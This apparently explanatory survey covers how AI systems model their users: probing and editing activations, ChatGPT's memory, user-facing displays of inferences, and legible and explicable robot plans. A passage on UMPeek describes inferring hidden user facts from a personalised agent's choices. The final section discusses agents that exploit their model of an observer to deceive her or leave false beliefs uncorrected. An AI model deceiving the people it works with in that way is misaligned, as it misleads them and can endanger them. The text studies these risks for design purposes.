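Yu and colleagues study a subject close to agent modelling. They ask language models how much to blame people in short stories, then look for what the models represent about each person, including whether the person acted intentionally and could have foreseen the harm. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader knowingly picks the one with workers inside, but the general doesn't know they are there. Strengthening "foreknowledge" in a model's activations should make it blame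 people more. Yu and colleagues report that some of these properties could be read from the activations and influenced the models' judgements in the direction that theories of human blame predict.

### Leaving other properties alone

An edit may work for the wrong reason if it changes several properties at once. In the shelling story, the platoon leader both knew about the workers and could have spared them, so a probe for one property may partly detect the other. Before editing, Yu and colleagues subtract from each direction the part that a weighted sum of the other properties' directions can reproduce. This removes overlap only with the properties they labelled, and concept leakage can leave information in places that no label covers.

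The developer should also check behaviour that ought to stay the same. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed their models towards "unknown", the models also began to answer "I don't know" to some questions they had been answering correctly. The share of these answers rose by 7 points in LLaMA, 3 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. An average over neutral sentences would not have revealed this loss of correct answers.

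Some side effects of an edit are acceptable. If a developer edits the rescue assistant to treat a rescuer as knowing the signal, the assistant should stop explaining the beeps to her, and it may predict a different route for her. Its estimate of how badly she is injured should not change. The developer needs to write down which changes are acceptable before running the edit, because almost any side effect can seem reasonable afterwards.

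### New people and new tasks

A random split of the data is a weak test of whether an account generalises, because the test cases resemble the training cases. Yu and colleagues sort their constructed stories into eight types of scenario, train on seven and test on the eighth. The developer of the rescue assistant should hold out whole teams as well as whole buildings.

A reading may score lower on new data because it has stopped working or because the data contain less evidence. Garg separated these causes in a network that combines the results of scientific studies, where he could calculate the best score any method could achieve. When he changed the data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still captured about 80% of what the network could add to a simple baseline. Similarly, a rescuer who works in radio silence gives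 the assistant less evidence, so its readings should become less certain.

Edits also need retesting, especially when the underlying model changes. Sadeghi and Becker transferred their directions from each model to the others. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the edits kept 44% to 93% of their effect. After an upgrade, a display could therefore still work while the control beside it had become much weaker.

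### Asking the model for a number

Asking a model to rate its own state is simpler. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what such ratings measure in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 conversations with each model. After every reply, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9, and used probes to track the same four states in its activations.

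The ratings carried little information about the state before the question. Where rating and probe were significantly and positively related, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the rating, while a reading taken just after it explained 13.6%. The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it by as much.

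Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32. In one LLaMA model, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness. So a report can depend on a model's internal state without being a good measurement of the state it names.

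The models were fairly small, and a probe read after the question may partly pick up the number the model is about to give. The experiment also concerned the models' own states, not their models of users. Still, a developer who asks an assistant how sure it is that a rescuer knows the signal faces the same risk that asking changes the state being measured. Even if the developer asks in a separate copy of the conversation, the number describes the state after the question. Reading the activations before and after asking would show how much the question changed them.

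### When editing a written profile changes little

Written profiles seem easy to check, because anyone can edit a sentence and see what happens. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) did this with a film recommender in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*. One language model summarises a user's reviews as a short profile. Another reads the profile and predicts how the user would rate each film.

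They changed a profile from liking romantic comedies to favouring crime and mystery, then had the model predict ratings for 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime. The edit moved the profile's position in the model's activations and raised the predicted ratings by an average of 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between genres. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

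Editing the activations directly had even less effect on the recommendations. The edit raised a probe's estimate that the user preferred crime films from 6% to 100%, partly because it used the same difference that the probe reads, but the average rank of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. The preference could be read and edited, but it did not determine which films ranked highest.

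Mamie and van den Bergh also tested whether the representation is true of the users. They labelled 1,500 users by the dominant genre of the films each had reviewed. Clusters of profiles in the activations matched these labels no better than chance, scoring 0.0008 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clusters reflected the profiles' wording. Any particular profile may still be accurate, but it would be a mistake to present the clusters as types of viewer.

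The likely cause is that the training data contained only films people had chosen and reviewed, so the data never paired a person with a film that didn't suit them. The model could do well by learning how generous each user was and how good each film was. When it had to pick out a film a user had liked from 99 that the user had never reviewed, it did no better than chance with titles and descriptions, and worse than ranking films by popularity. An older method trained to rank films did much better, so the data contained information about taste. Training the profile model to rank might fix the problem, but nobody has tested that here.

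The researchers also repeated the saliency check from 2018. Of the 20 profile words that seemed to matter most to the trained model, 11 were also in the top 20 for a network with random weights.

They still conclude that users can edit their profiles to steer the predictions closer to reality, but these experiments do not support that conclusion. A user who corrected such a profile would see the new text but get nearly the same list of films. Before letting users edit their profiles, a developer should try the corrections users are likely to make and check whether the recommendations change.

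## Showing people what the system believes about them

A rescuer might never see an assistant's estimate that she doesn't know the signal, even if the estimate passes all these checks. The developer still has to decide whether to show it to her, how to express the assistant's confidence, whether to list the evidence, and what she can do if she disagrees. For example, she could correct the estimate, pin it so that later evidence can't change it, or delete it. Designers of educational software faced these choices long before there were language model inferences to display.

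### Opening the model to students

A user model is scrutable if the person it describes can inspect it, see how it affects the system and change it. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), the computer scientist Judy Kay defined a user model as any individual, dynamic and explicit model that a system holds about its user. By that definition, a chatbot's representation of its user in its activations becomes a user model only when someone makes it explicit, for example with a probe.

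An early scrutable system was Tutor3, a teaching program from the University of Sydney that adapted its material to each student. Students could see how it had adapted the material and change their user model to alter the result. In a small qualitative evaluation, *How to give the user a sense of control* (2003) found that participants could generally do both, but it also reported serious challenges. Users of any such system seldom inspect their user model, because doing so interrupts their work. They need the controls mainly when something has gone wrong, so the controls must be easy to find and use without training.

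In education research, a learner model is a system's estimate of what a student knows, and an open learner model is one the student can see. OLMlets, from the University of Birmingham, showed students their estimated knowledge and likely misconceptions. It presented each misconception as a guess, starting with the words "You may believe that…". Susan Bull's *Open Learner Models for Language Learning* gives figures for eight courses in 2005 and 2006, with 245 learner models. Students answered 35,467 questions and looked at their estimated knowledge 33,759 times, almost once per question. They compared themselves with other students 3,668 times.

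Students clearly used the display, but these counts don't show whether it was accurate or helped them learn. In *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, Bull and Kay (2013) make the educational case that seeing the model leads students to think about their own knowledge. A slightly wrong estimate might even help a student who stops to work out why it is wrong. A rescuer has no time for that, so a display is only useful to her if it helps correct the assistant's mistakes.

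Steven Tanimoto's *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models* identifies two conflicts that also apply beyond education. A more complete display is harder to understand, and giving students more control can make the model less valid. A student who raises her own score in algebra, for example, may get exercises she can't do. Some learner models therefore let students add evidence or argue for a different score without letting them overwrite it. The rescue assistant could similarly store the rescuer's correction beside its own estimate, use it, and ask her again if her behaviour keeps contradicting the correction.

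### A live display in a chatbot

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) found that most interfaces to a neural network's internals serve expert auditors. Chen and colleagues designed TalkTuner for ordinary users instead. Beside the conversation, it shows what their probes detect about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each attribute starts as "unknown", then changes to the most likely category with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Users can open a menu to see the other categories, and can pin a category at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot answer again.

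The researchers tested TalkTuner with 11 women and eight men. Nine had doctorates, nine had college degrees and one had a master's, and most had a background in science or technology. Each participant asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the display for another, and a chatbot with the display and its controls for the third.

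After six turns of conversation, the display matched participants' reported age, gender and education in 78% of cases. Over all turns, including early ones when the chatbot had little information, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The reading probes had scored at least 94% on synthetic conversations, so those scores were a poor predictor of accuracy with real users. The study is too small to show how large the difference between men and women is in general, but several women were frustrated by the mistakes.

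The display could be informative even when it was wrong about the user. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as female, and it was recommending dresses. The display accurately showed the false assumption behind the recommendations, and the researchers observed several such cases. Adjusting the display to match users' real attributes would hide these errors without improving the chatbot's advice.

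Participants wanted to see the user model (an average of 6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00). They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chatbot. But five felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy, including that advertisers would use the information. One participant said of the user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Another pointed out that someone with a low income might not enjoy having to correct the model by selecting "low".

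Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to "low". Three participants got more detailed answers after changing their gender to male. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had modelled them, and trust often fell when they discovered stereotyped answers. Losing trust was reasonable because they had found a real fault, but trusting the chatbot more because it modelled them accurately is harder to justify, since it can infer a traveller's age correctly and still give wrong flight information.

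### What ChatGPT wrote about its users

A chatbot with a memory can carry a mistake about someone into later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had written. They recruited 80 regular users, who requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated it to the study. Of these users, 65 had memory entries.

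Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message containing an explicit instruction such as "remember" or "add to memory". The researchers conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. Their search for set phrases may have missed some requests, especially as most participants lived in Europe and may not always have written in English. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT's logs and memory, uses approximate matching to allow for typos and mixed languages. Still, the researchers' search would have had to miss more than 900 requests for users to have initiated even half the entries.

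Just over half the entries (52%) contained what Dash and colleagues call psychological insights, which are statements about someone's emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs or non-literal meaning. Many were less intimate than the term suggests. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of this group, and emotions in 14%. Some entries were personal, such as one about a user's loneliness. Another entry recorded that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and had then learned. The rescue assistant needs entries like that, which record what someone didn't know and when that changed.

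The researchers also report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history. It is a weak test of accuracy, because "the user is vegetarian" and "the user is not vegetarian" differ by only one word. The history also included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so a new memory could match an old mistake. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that had prompted it, the overlap was 47%.

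In a better test, GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each entry. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings may be unfair, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. Others reflect inferences that went too far, such as an entry saying that a user likes Nirvana because they asked for similar bands. Even a well-supported entry can be false, because people also type things that aren't about themselves.

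GPT-4o classified 7% of entries as containing data in the law's special categories, such as health, and identified health information in the memories of 35% of participants. These shares are uncertain because GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched the researchers' only 74% of the time. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user asks, but users still have reason to check their ChatGPT memories for such details rather than rely on the policy.

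### How the controls have changed

Dash and colleagues studied a list of separate memories, which is no longer ChatGPT's main memory system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the change. The original list, launched in 2024, relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. The 4% figure suggests that those cues were seldom explicit instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws information from past chats without being asked. A more capable version, released in June 2026, revises memories as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

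Users can now read a summary of these memories, correct it and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes a feature called Sources, which can appear below an answer and list the chats, files or emails that helped personalise it. This shows users some of the evidence for an inference when it affects them. Google began offering a similar summary for its chatbot Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can see, edit and delete its contents.

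ChatGPT's controls have important limits:

- The summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use, and Sources may not list everything that shaped an answer. A user who finds no mistakes in the summary can't conclude that there are none.
- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something but doesn't delete the source.
- Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to find every chat, file and connected app that contains it.

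The older list was easier to audit because each entry had a fixed wording and a message that had prompted it. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to it. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they had used the list to configure ChatGPT and found the change disruptive. A few complaints don't show what most users want, but they point to a difference between instructions people write deliberately and impressions the system forms. An automatic process shouldn't be able to rewrite those instructions.

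The 96% figure therefore describes an older system and may not apply to the current one. OpenAI now intends ChatGPT to form memories without being asked, so the share of entries that users requested matters less than whether they can find and correct the others. A memory page also doesn't show everything that affects an answer, because a chatbot may infer someone's income from the current conversation and adjust its advice without saving the inference.

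### Which inferences people accept

A memory may contain only what someone said, but an inference goes beyond that. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for help with an email requesting sick leave, it could infer that she feels under pressure at work. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to such inferences about themselves. They adapted the General User Model to process exported ChatGPT histories and linked each inference to the messages behind it.

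Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the results, and each then rated about 12 inferences. Participants chose half of these because they stood out, and the system chose the other half, those it had scored as most sensitive. Across 215 ratings, participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5. They reported far more interest than distress, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

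Participants' comfort with an inference depended on how surprising it was as well as how intrusive. Comfort averaged 4.82 for inferences they rated lowest on both, 3.17 for those that were intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. Showing the evidence for an inference may therefore help in some cases by making clear how the system reached it. The evidence won't make an inference less unwelcome, but it lets people see whether the system misinterpreted something or detected more than they expected.

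Many of the mistakes came from the system misunderstanding why someone had typed something. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a business class, and the system inferred an interest in acting. Another had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. A third complained that the system had treated a single request as a lasting habit. Participants also rated 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate as not useful for the system to know. Some used ChatGPT mainly for work, for example, and saw no reason for it to remember their families.

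Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what. The table gives average comfort out of 5 for all inferences and for the two types with the clearest difference.

| Use of the inference | All | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools take actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

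The study paired each user of the information with one purpose, so it can't show which of the two made people uncomfortable. About half the participants didn't clearly distinguish outside tools from advertisers. The sample was small and familiar with AI, and people who were very worried about privacy may have been less likely to volunteer their chat histories. The averages may therefore overstate how comfortable the public would be, but the reasons participants gave are useful for design.

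### Matching the control to the problem

Monteiro and colleagues argue that a single opt-out doesn't suit these different complaints. If an inference is wrong, people need to be able to correct or withdraw it. If it is accurate but private, they may want to keep it but restrict who can use it. If it was useful for only one task, it should expire. People also want to give approval before outsiders use an inference, but being asked for permission before every action would soon become a burden.

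A pin suits a stable fact that the system keeps getting wrong, such as someone's gender, but it is a poor choice for anything that changes. If a rescuer pins "knows the signal" and later turns out to have confused one beep with two, the assistant would keep ignoring the evidence. If a user deletes an inference instead, a system that still has the original data may make it again. It could prevent this by keeping a note that she rejected the inference, but it should tell her that the note exists.

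For the rescuer, the best display is probably one short message when it matters, such as "You may not have been told what two beeps mean. You passed two doors after hearing them." She could answer "I know" or "Tell me" with one press. The message gives the evidence, and its wording shows that the assistant is unsure. A figure of 74% would help her little while she is moving, but it belongs in the full record that she and the developer can read later. The message also leaves out her age, her stress level and anything else that wouldn't change what she does next.

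Her answer must then change the assistant's behaviour. A control that changes almost nothing, like the film recommender's editable profiles, may be worse than none, because the user will believe she has fixed the problem.

### When other people can work out the model

If a system displays its model of a user, anyone who shares her account or picks up her phone could learn in a minute what would take hours to find in her chats. One protection is to show the model only to her and let her decide who else sees it. People may be willing to share when they see a benefit. Bull describes a group of 31 learner models, of which students had opened 25 to all their instructors under their own names.

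However, hiding the model doesn't guarantee privacy. A personal agent that arranges meals or meetings makes choices that reflect what it knows about its user. If it always picks vegetarian restaurants, whoever handles the bookings can guess that the user doesn't eat meat. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how much an outsider could learn this way. Their method, UMPeek, makes only ordinary requests and has no access to the agent's memory. It infers facts about the user from the agent's choices and keeps those that later choices support.

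The researchers scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method recovers many of the facts and makes few false claims. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.62, while the best of seven existing methods scored 0.10. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, the corresponding averages were 0.50 and 0.18. The commercial tests used invented users and only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service had retained each fact. These tests therefore show that the leak exists in real products, but not how often it would affect real people.

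Defences that screened individual responses left much of the information recoverable. Stricter control across a series of requests reduced the leak but also made the agent less useful to its user. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because an agent can't act on a preference without giving any sign of it. A developer can still limit which facts the agent uses with each outsider. ChatGPT's project-only memory is a basic version of this. It keeps what users discuss in one project from affecting chats elsewhere (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT release notes*).

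The rescue assistant has the same problem. It might hide its estimate that the rescuer "does not know the signal" from the coordinator but keep advising him to send someone else to rooms with double beeps, and he could soon guess why. If the rescuer has asked to keep the estimate private, the assistant should explain the signal to her and not base its advice to him on the estimate, unless a victim's safety depends on it.

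### Whether a display legitimises profiling

Showing people their profiles could make profiling seem more acceptable than it should be. Participants in both user studies often reacted with curiosity, and one TalkTuner participant found it reassuring that the chatbot formed impressions of people much as humans do. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing a privacy dashboard reduced people's concern. A company could therefore make its users less worried without collecting less data about them. Users might also mistake a tidy summary for the whole profile.

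The usual reply is that the profile exists either way, so people are better off seeing it. This is convincing for TalkTuner, because the chatbot would still have recommended dresses to the man it classified as a woman if the classification had been hidden. The display gave users evidence of unfair treatment that would have been hard to find in a single conversation. It also made some of them trust the chatbot less, which suggests that it did more than reassure them.

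The reply is weaker when someone must create a profile in order to display it. Monteiro and colleagues had to generate inferences from old chats, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT may never have drawn the same ones. Even a probe turns a diffuse pattern of activations into a label, and once someone stores that label, others can search for it, sell it or demand it in court. The argument therefore supports showing people what a system already uses, but not inferring more about them to fill a dashboard. A developer can reduce the risk by computing the readings during the conversation and discarding them afterwards.

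With written memories, the profile exists because a company decided to keep one. Users should be able to read the profile or refuse to have one, and the service should still work reasonably well if they refuse. The rescue assistant's record is easier to defend because the assistant needs one fact about the rescuer for one purpose and can delete it when the mission ends.

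## Making the agent's own behaviour understandable

The rescuer can correct what the assistant believes about her, but she also needs to understand what it does. Suppose a robot is searching the building with her and takes a 16-step route to a room that is only 10 steps away on her map. The robot knows that rubble blocks the shorter route, but she doesn't, so the robot seems to her to have made a mistake. To foresee her confusion and work out what to tell her, the robot needs a model of what she knows and expects. The two requirements from 2021 are therefore connected, because an agent can make itself understood only if it has some understanding of its observer.

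With that model, the robot can either change its behaviour to fit what she expects or keep its plan and tell her what she is missing.

### Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

Researchers had studied several properties of understandable behaviour separately, under conflicting assumptions, until Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, defined them in one framework. The observer has several hypotheses about the agent, such as that it is heading for room A or for room B, and updates them by Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. She also has an "unknown" hypothesis, like the "other" goal there, for anything she hasn't thought of. It gains probability when the agent does something that her specific hypotheses make very unlikely. The framework defines three properties:

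- **Legible** behaviour reveals the agent's goal, preferably early. Its score is P(true goal | behaviour so far).
- **Predictable** behaviour lets the observer foresee what the agent will do next. Its score is P(rest of the behaviour | behaviour so far). Earlier definitions assumed that she already knew the goal, so predictable behaviour was whatever she would expect for that goal.
- **Explicable** behaviour fits at least one of the observer's specific hypotheses. Its score is 1 − P(unknown | behaviour so far).

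Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of an office robot that could be delivering either coffee or mail. A route that is the shortest for both deliveries is explicable, but it isn't legible because it fits both goals equally well. A route that is the shortest only for coffee is also legible. If the robot enters a passage with only one way forward, its next moves are predictable even though the observer can't tell what it is delivering.

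### Why the clearest path is not the expected one

A robot can move as people expect and still leave its goal unclear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictability and legibility can conflict because they depend on inferences in opposite directions. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer would expect given the robot's goal, and legible when the observer can infer the goal from the motion.

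In a longer account, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score a path's predictability as exp(−cost), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. To score legibility, they average the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part. They calculate that probability as

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

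where the extra cost is how much more it costs to reach the goal by way of the path so far than to go there directly.

Suppose two doors are 10 metres ahead of the robot, A two metres to its left and B two metres to its right. The robot is going to B, each metre costs 1, and the observer initially considers both doors equally likely. The table gives her probability for B when the robot is five metres ahead of its starting point. The last column also includes the unknown hypothesis, which is assumed to fit every path as well as B fits a path five metres longer than the shortest path to B.

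| Path to B | Extra distance | Probability of B, two doors only | Probability of B, with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 m | 68% | 67% |
| Bends to 3 m right | 0.7 m | 88% | 87% |
| Bends to 10 m right | 10.4 m | 97% | Below 1% |

The small bend makes the robot's goal much clearer with little downside. With the large bend, an observer who considers only the two doors is almost certain that the goal is B, but one who also considers the unknown hypothesis decides that she has no idea what the robot is doing. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable behaviour is also illegible. Earlier definitions of legibility missed this because they gave the unknown hypothesis a probability of zero.

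Dragan and Srinivasa tested direct and exaggerated paths with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a human hand or a two-armed robot called HERB reaching for one of two objects. Some participants rated how well the path matched what they expected, and the direct path scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, with higher scores for earlier correct answers. The exaggerated path scored 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would score 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

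HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct path more predictable. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. To follow the path an observer expects, a robot needs to know what that observer thinks it can do.

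In a second experiment, 297 people watched the dot take increasingly exaggerated paths. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of each path. They were less confident about the goal with the most extreme path than with a moderate one, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object. This supports including the unknown hypothesis. Dragan and Srinivasa's own solution is to limit how inefficient a legible path can be.

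### Finding the fact that explains the plan

The robot on the 16-step route has a good plan that looks bad on the rescuer's map. It can solve this by correcting her map, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call model reconciliation. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot needs to explain itself when

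*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ) but *C*(π, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ)

where *M*ᴿ is the robot's model and *M*ᴴ is the human's. A complete explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M*ᴴ into a model in which π is a best plan. The smallest such set is a minimally complete explanation.

The shortest route on the rescuer's map takes 10 steps, and the robot's route takes 16. When the robot tells her that rubble blocks the main corridor, she can rule out the 10-step route. If her map shows no other route shorter than 16 steps, that fact is enough to explain the robot's choice. The robot can leave out every other difference between their maps, such as a collapsed ceiling in another wing. If her map also shows a 12-step route across a floor that has since given way, the robot has to tell her about the floor too.

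To find the smallest set, the robot starts from the human's model and tries sets of corrections, smaller ones first, until its plan is the best one under the corrected model. It has to solve a planning problem for each set it tries, and ten differences allow 1,024 possible models. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The explanations needed only two or three facts in four block-stacking problems with ten differences, but four or all five in delivery problems with five differences.

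A short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose the rescuer's map wrongly shows a locked door on a 12-step route. The robot knows that the door is open but that the floor behind it has collapsed. It doesn't need to mention the floor, because she already thinks the route is closed. If she later finds the door open, the 16-step route will look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this by including enough facts that no later correction can undo it, so the robot would mention the floor from the start.

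### How people give and use these explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the approach in a mock search-and-rescue task in which rubble had made one partner's map inaccurate. Playing the robot, 22 people annotated a teammate's map to justify 12 plans. Participants who only had to show that each plan was valid and the best available mostly listed every difference between the maps. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants generally agreed that map corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some comparing the plan's cost with that of an alternative.

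In the second study, 27 people played a commander who had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They could give up a few points for an explanation, and those who did usually judged the plan correctly. However, the robot never proposed an unworkable plan, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice if the robot's own map were wrong.

The robot could also avoid explaining by following a plan that looked best on the commander's map, or compromise between the two approaches. The table shows the average cost of each option.

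| Robot's choice | Facts explained | Cost of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan that fits the human's map | None | 16 |

The averages come from different sets of maps, so the ratios are only approximate, but behaving as expected can clearly make the agent much less efficient. It also didn't remove the need for explanations, since people still asked for one about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. Their method assumes that people can find the best plan as reliably as a computer can, which is unlikely for a rescuer in a hurry.

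### When the robot doesn't know what she knows

The original method also assumes that the robot has the human's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a later version whose explanations work for several possible models of the user. If the robot isn't sure whether the rescuer has heard about the collapsed floor, it could mention the collapse anyway.

Another solution is to infer what the person believes from her question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that does this for a wheelchair-mounted robot that helps people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether it can do what the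 user wants, whether it has located the cup, and whether something else has to happen first. The system then gives the user the first mismatch it finds as the explanation.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its own model. In the building, the rescuer might know that another team has just cleared the rubble. If an explanation could only correct her map, it would replace her true belief with a false one.

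The Mirror Agent Model handles the missing information by assuming that the observer's model has the same structure as the agent's. Persiani and Hellström (2022) use it to combine results from two of their earlier papers. The agent has one probabilistic model of how it chooses its behaviour and a copy that represents how the observer explains that behaviour. The two have the same variables but can assign them different probabilities. The agent then chooses words or actions that bring the copy's conclusions closer to the agent's real intention.

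For example, the agent can first mention the step of its plan that most increases the probability the observer gives to the true plan. Suppose the rescuer considers six plans equally likely, and three of them, including the true one, involve the stairs. If the robot says it will climb the stairs, the probability of the true plan rises from 1/6 to 1/3. If only the true plan involves taking a stretcher to room 12, mentioning that step identifies the plan. In a user study, people guessed the robot's goal much sooner with this method than when they heard the steps from first to last or last to first. The most informative steps were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal.

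The same idea can make a learned policy more legible. When choosing an action, the agent adds α log P(its policy | state, action) to the action's usual value, using the probability from the observer's model. Persiani and Hellström tested this with agents that earned rewards for walking on one colour while crossing tunnels with obstacles. With α at 1, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.48, and the share of tunnels completed fell from 99% to 95%. With α at 5, legibility reached only 0.51 and completion fell to 87%. The legibility scores came from the assumed observer, so they don't show that people would find the behaviour clearer.

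A mirrored model can represent a rescuer's belief that the corridor is clear, because "corridor clear" is one of the robot's own variables, but not her belief that the robot is afraid of the dark if the robot has no variable for fear. Persiani and Hellström reply that a larger model could always include both the robot's variables and the rescuer's. But someone would then have to find out which variables she uses, which is the work mirroring was meant to avoid.

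### A language model that teaches people about itself

Language models can adapt an explanation during a conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that they do so on their own initiative, over several turns, using a model of what the user knows and misunderstands. The paper compares this to teaching, because a teacher succeeds only if the student understands. A good teacher also sets tasks slightly beyond what the student can manage alone. For example, a chess system could find out that a player understands sacrifices but not long-term positional play, then use puzzles to introduce an unfamiliar strategy in small steps.

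The paper suggests testing what people have learned by asking them to predict the model's behaviour in new cases. If a user has learned a model's criteria for a good answer, she should be able to predict how it will rate answers she hasn't discussed with it. This is a stricter test than asking whether the explanation was clear. But conversations will differ from person to person, which makes controlled comparisons difficult. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

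A related experiment suggests that people can easily overestimate how much they have learned from a model's explanations, so their confidence is a poor measure of their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. GPT-4 is an old model and didn't adapt its explanations to each person, so a current model that did might help more.

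According to the proposal, even cooperative models often can't explain their own behaviour, much as native speakers can't always state the grammar they use. It suggests that the user and the model could work out the reasons together by testing examples.

### When the acceptable explanation is not the accurate one

An agent that knows what its observer expects can also use this knowledge to mislead her. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell whether the agent's behaviour is leading her to a true or a false conclusion. They define a deception score that rises as the probability she gives to the agent's true model falls, so it is almost exactly the reverse of legibility. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also extends the mathematics of legible movement to deception.

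A robot can leave someone with a false belief without anyone intending harm. Suppose it takes the route on the rescuer's map and clears the rubble on the way without telling her. Its behaviour is explicable, but she doesn't learn that her map is out of date and may rely on it in the next corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues say that such explicable behaviour could be considered a white lie. They suggest a stricter version in which the agent considers only plans that are best in its own model, then chooses the one closest to what the observer expects. They call this a lie by omission because it still leaves the observer's false beliefs uncorrected. A robot should therefore correct a belief that could endanger the rescuer even when she finds nothing odd in its behaviour.

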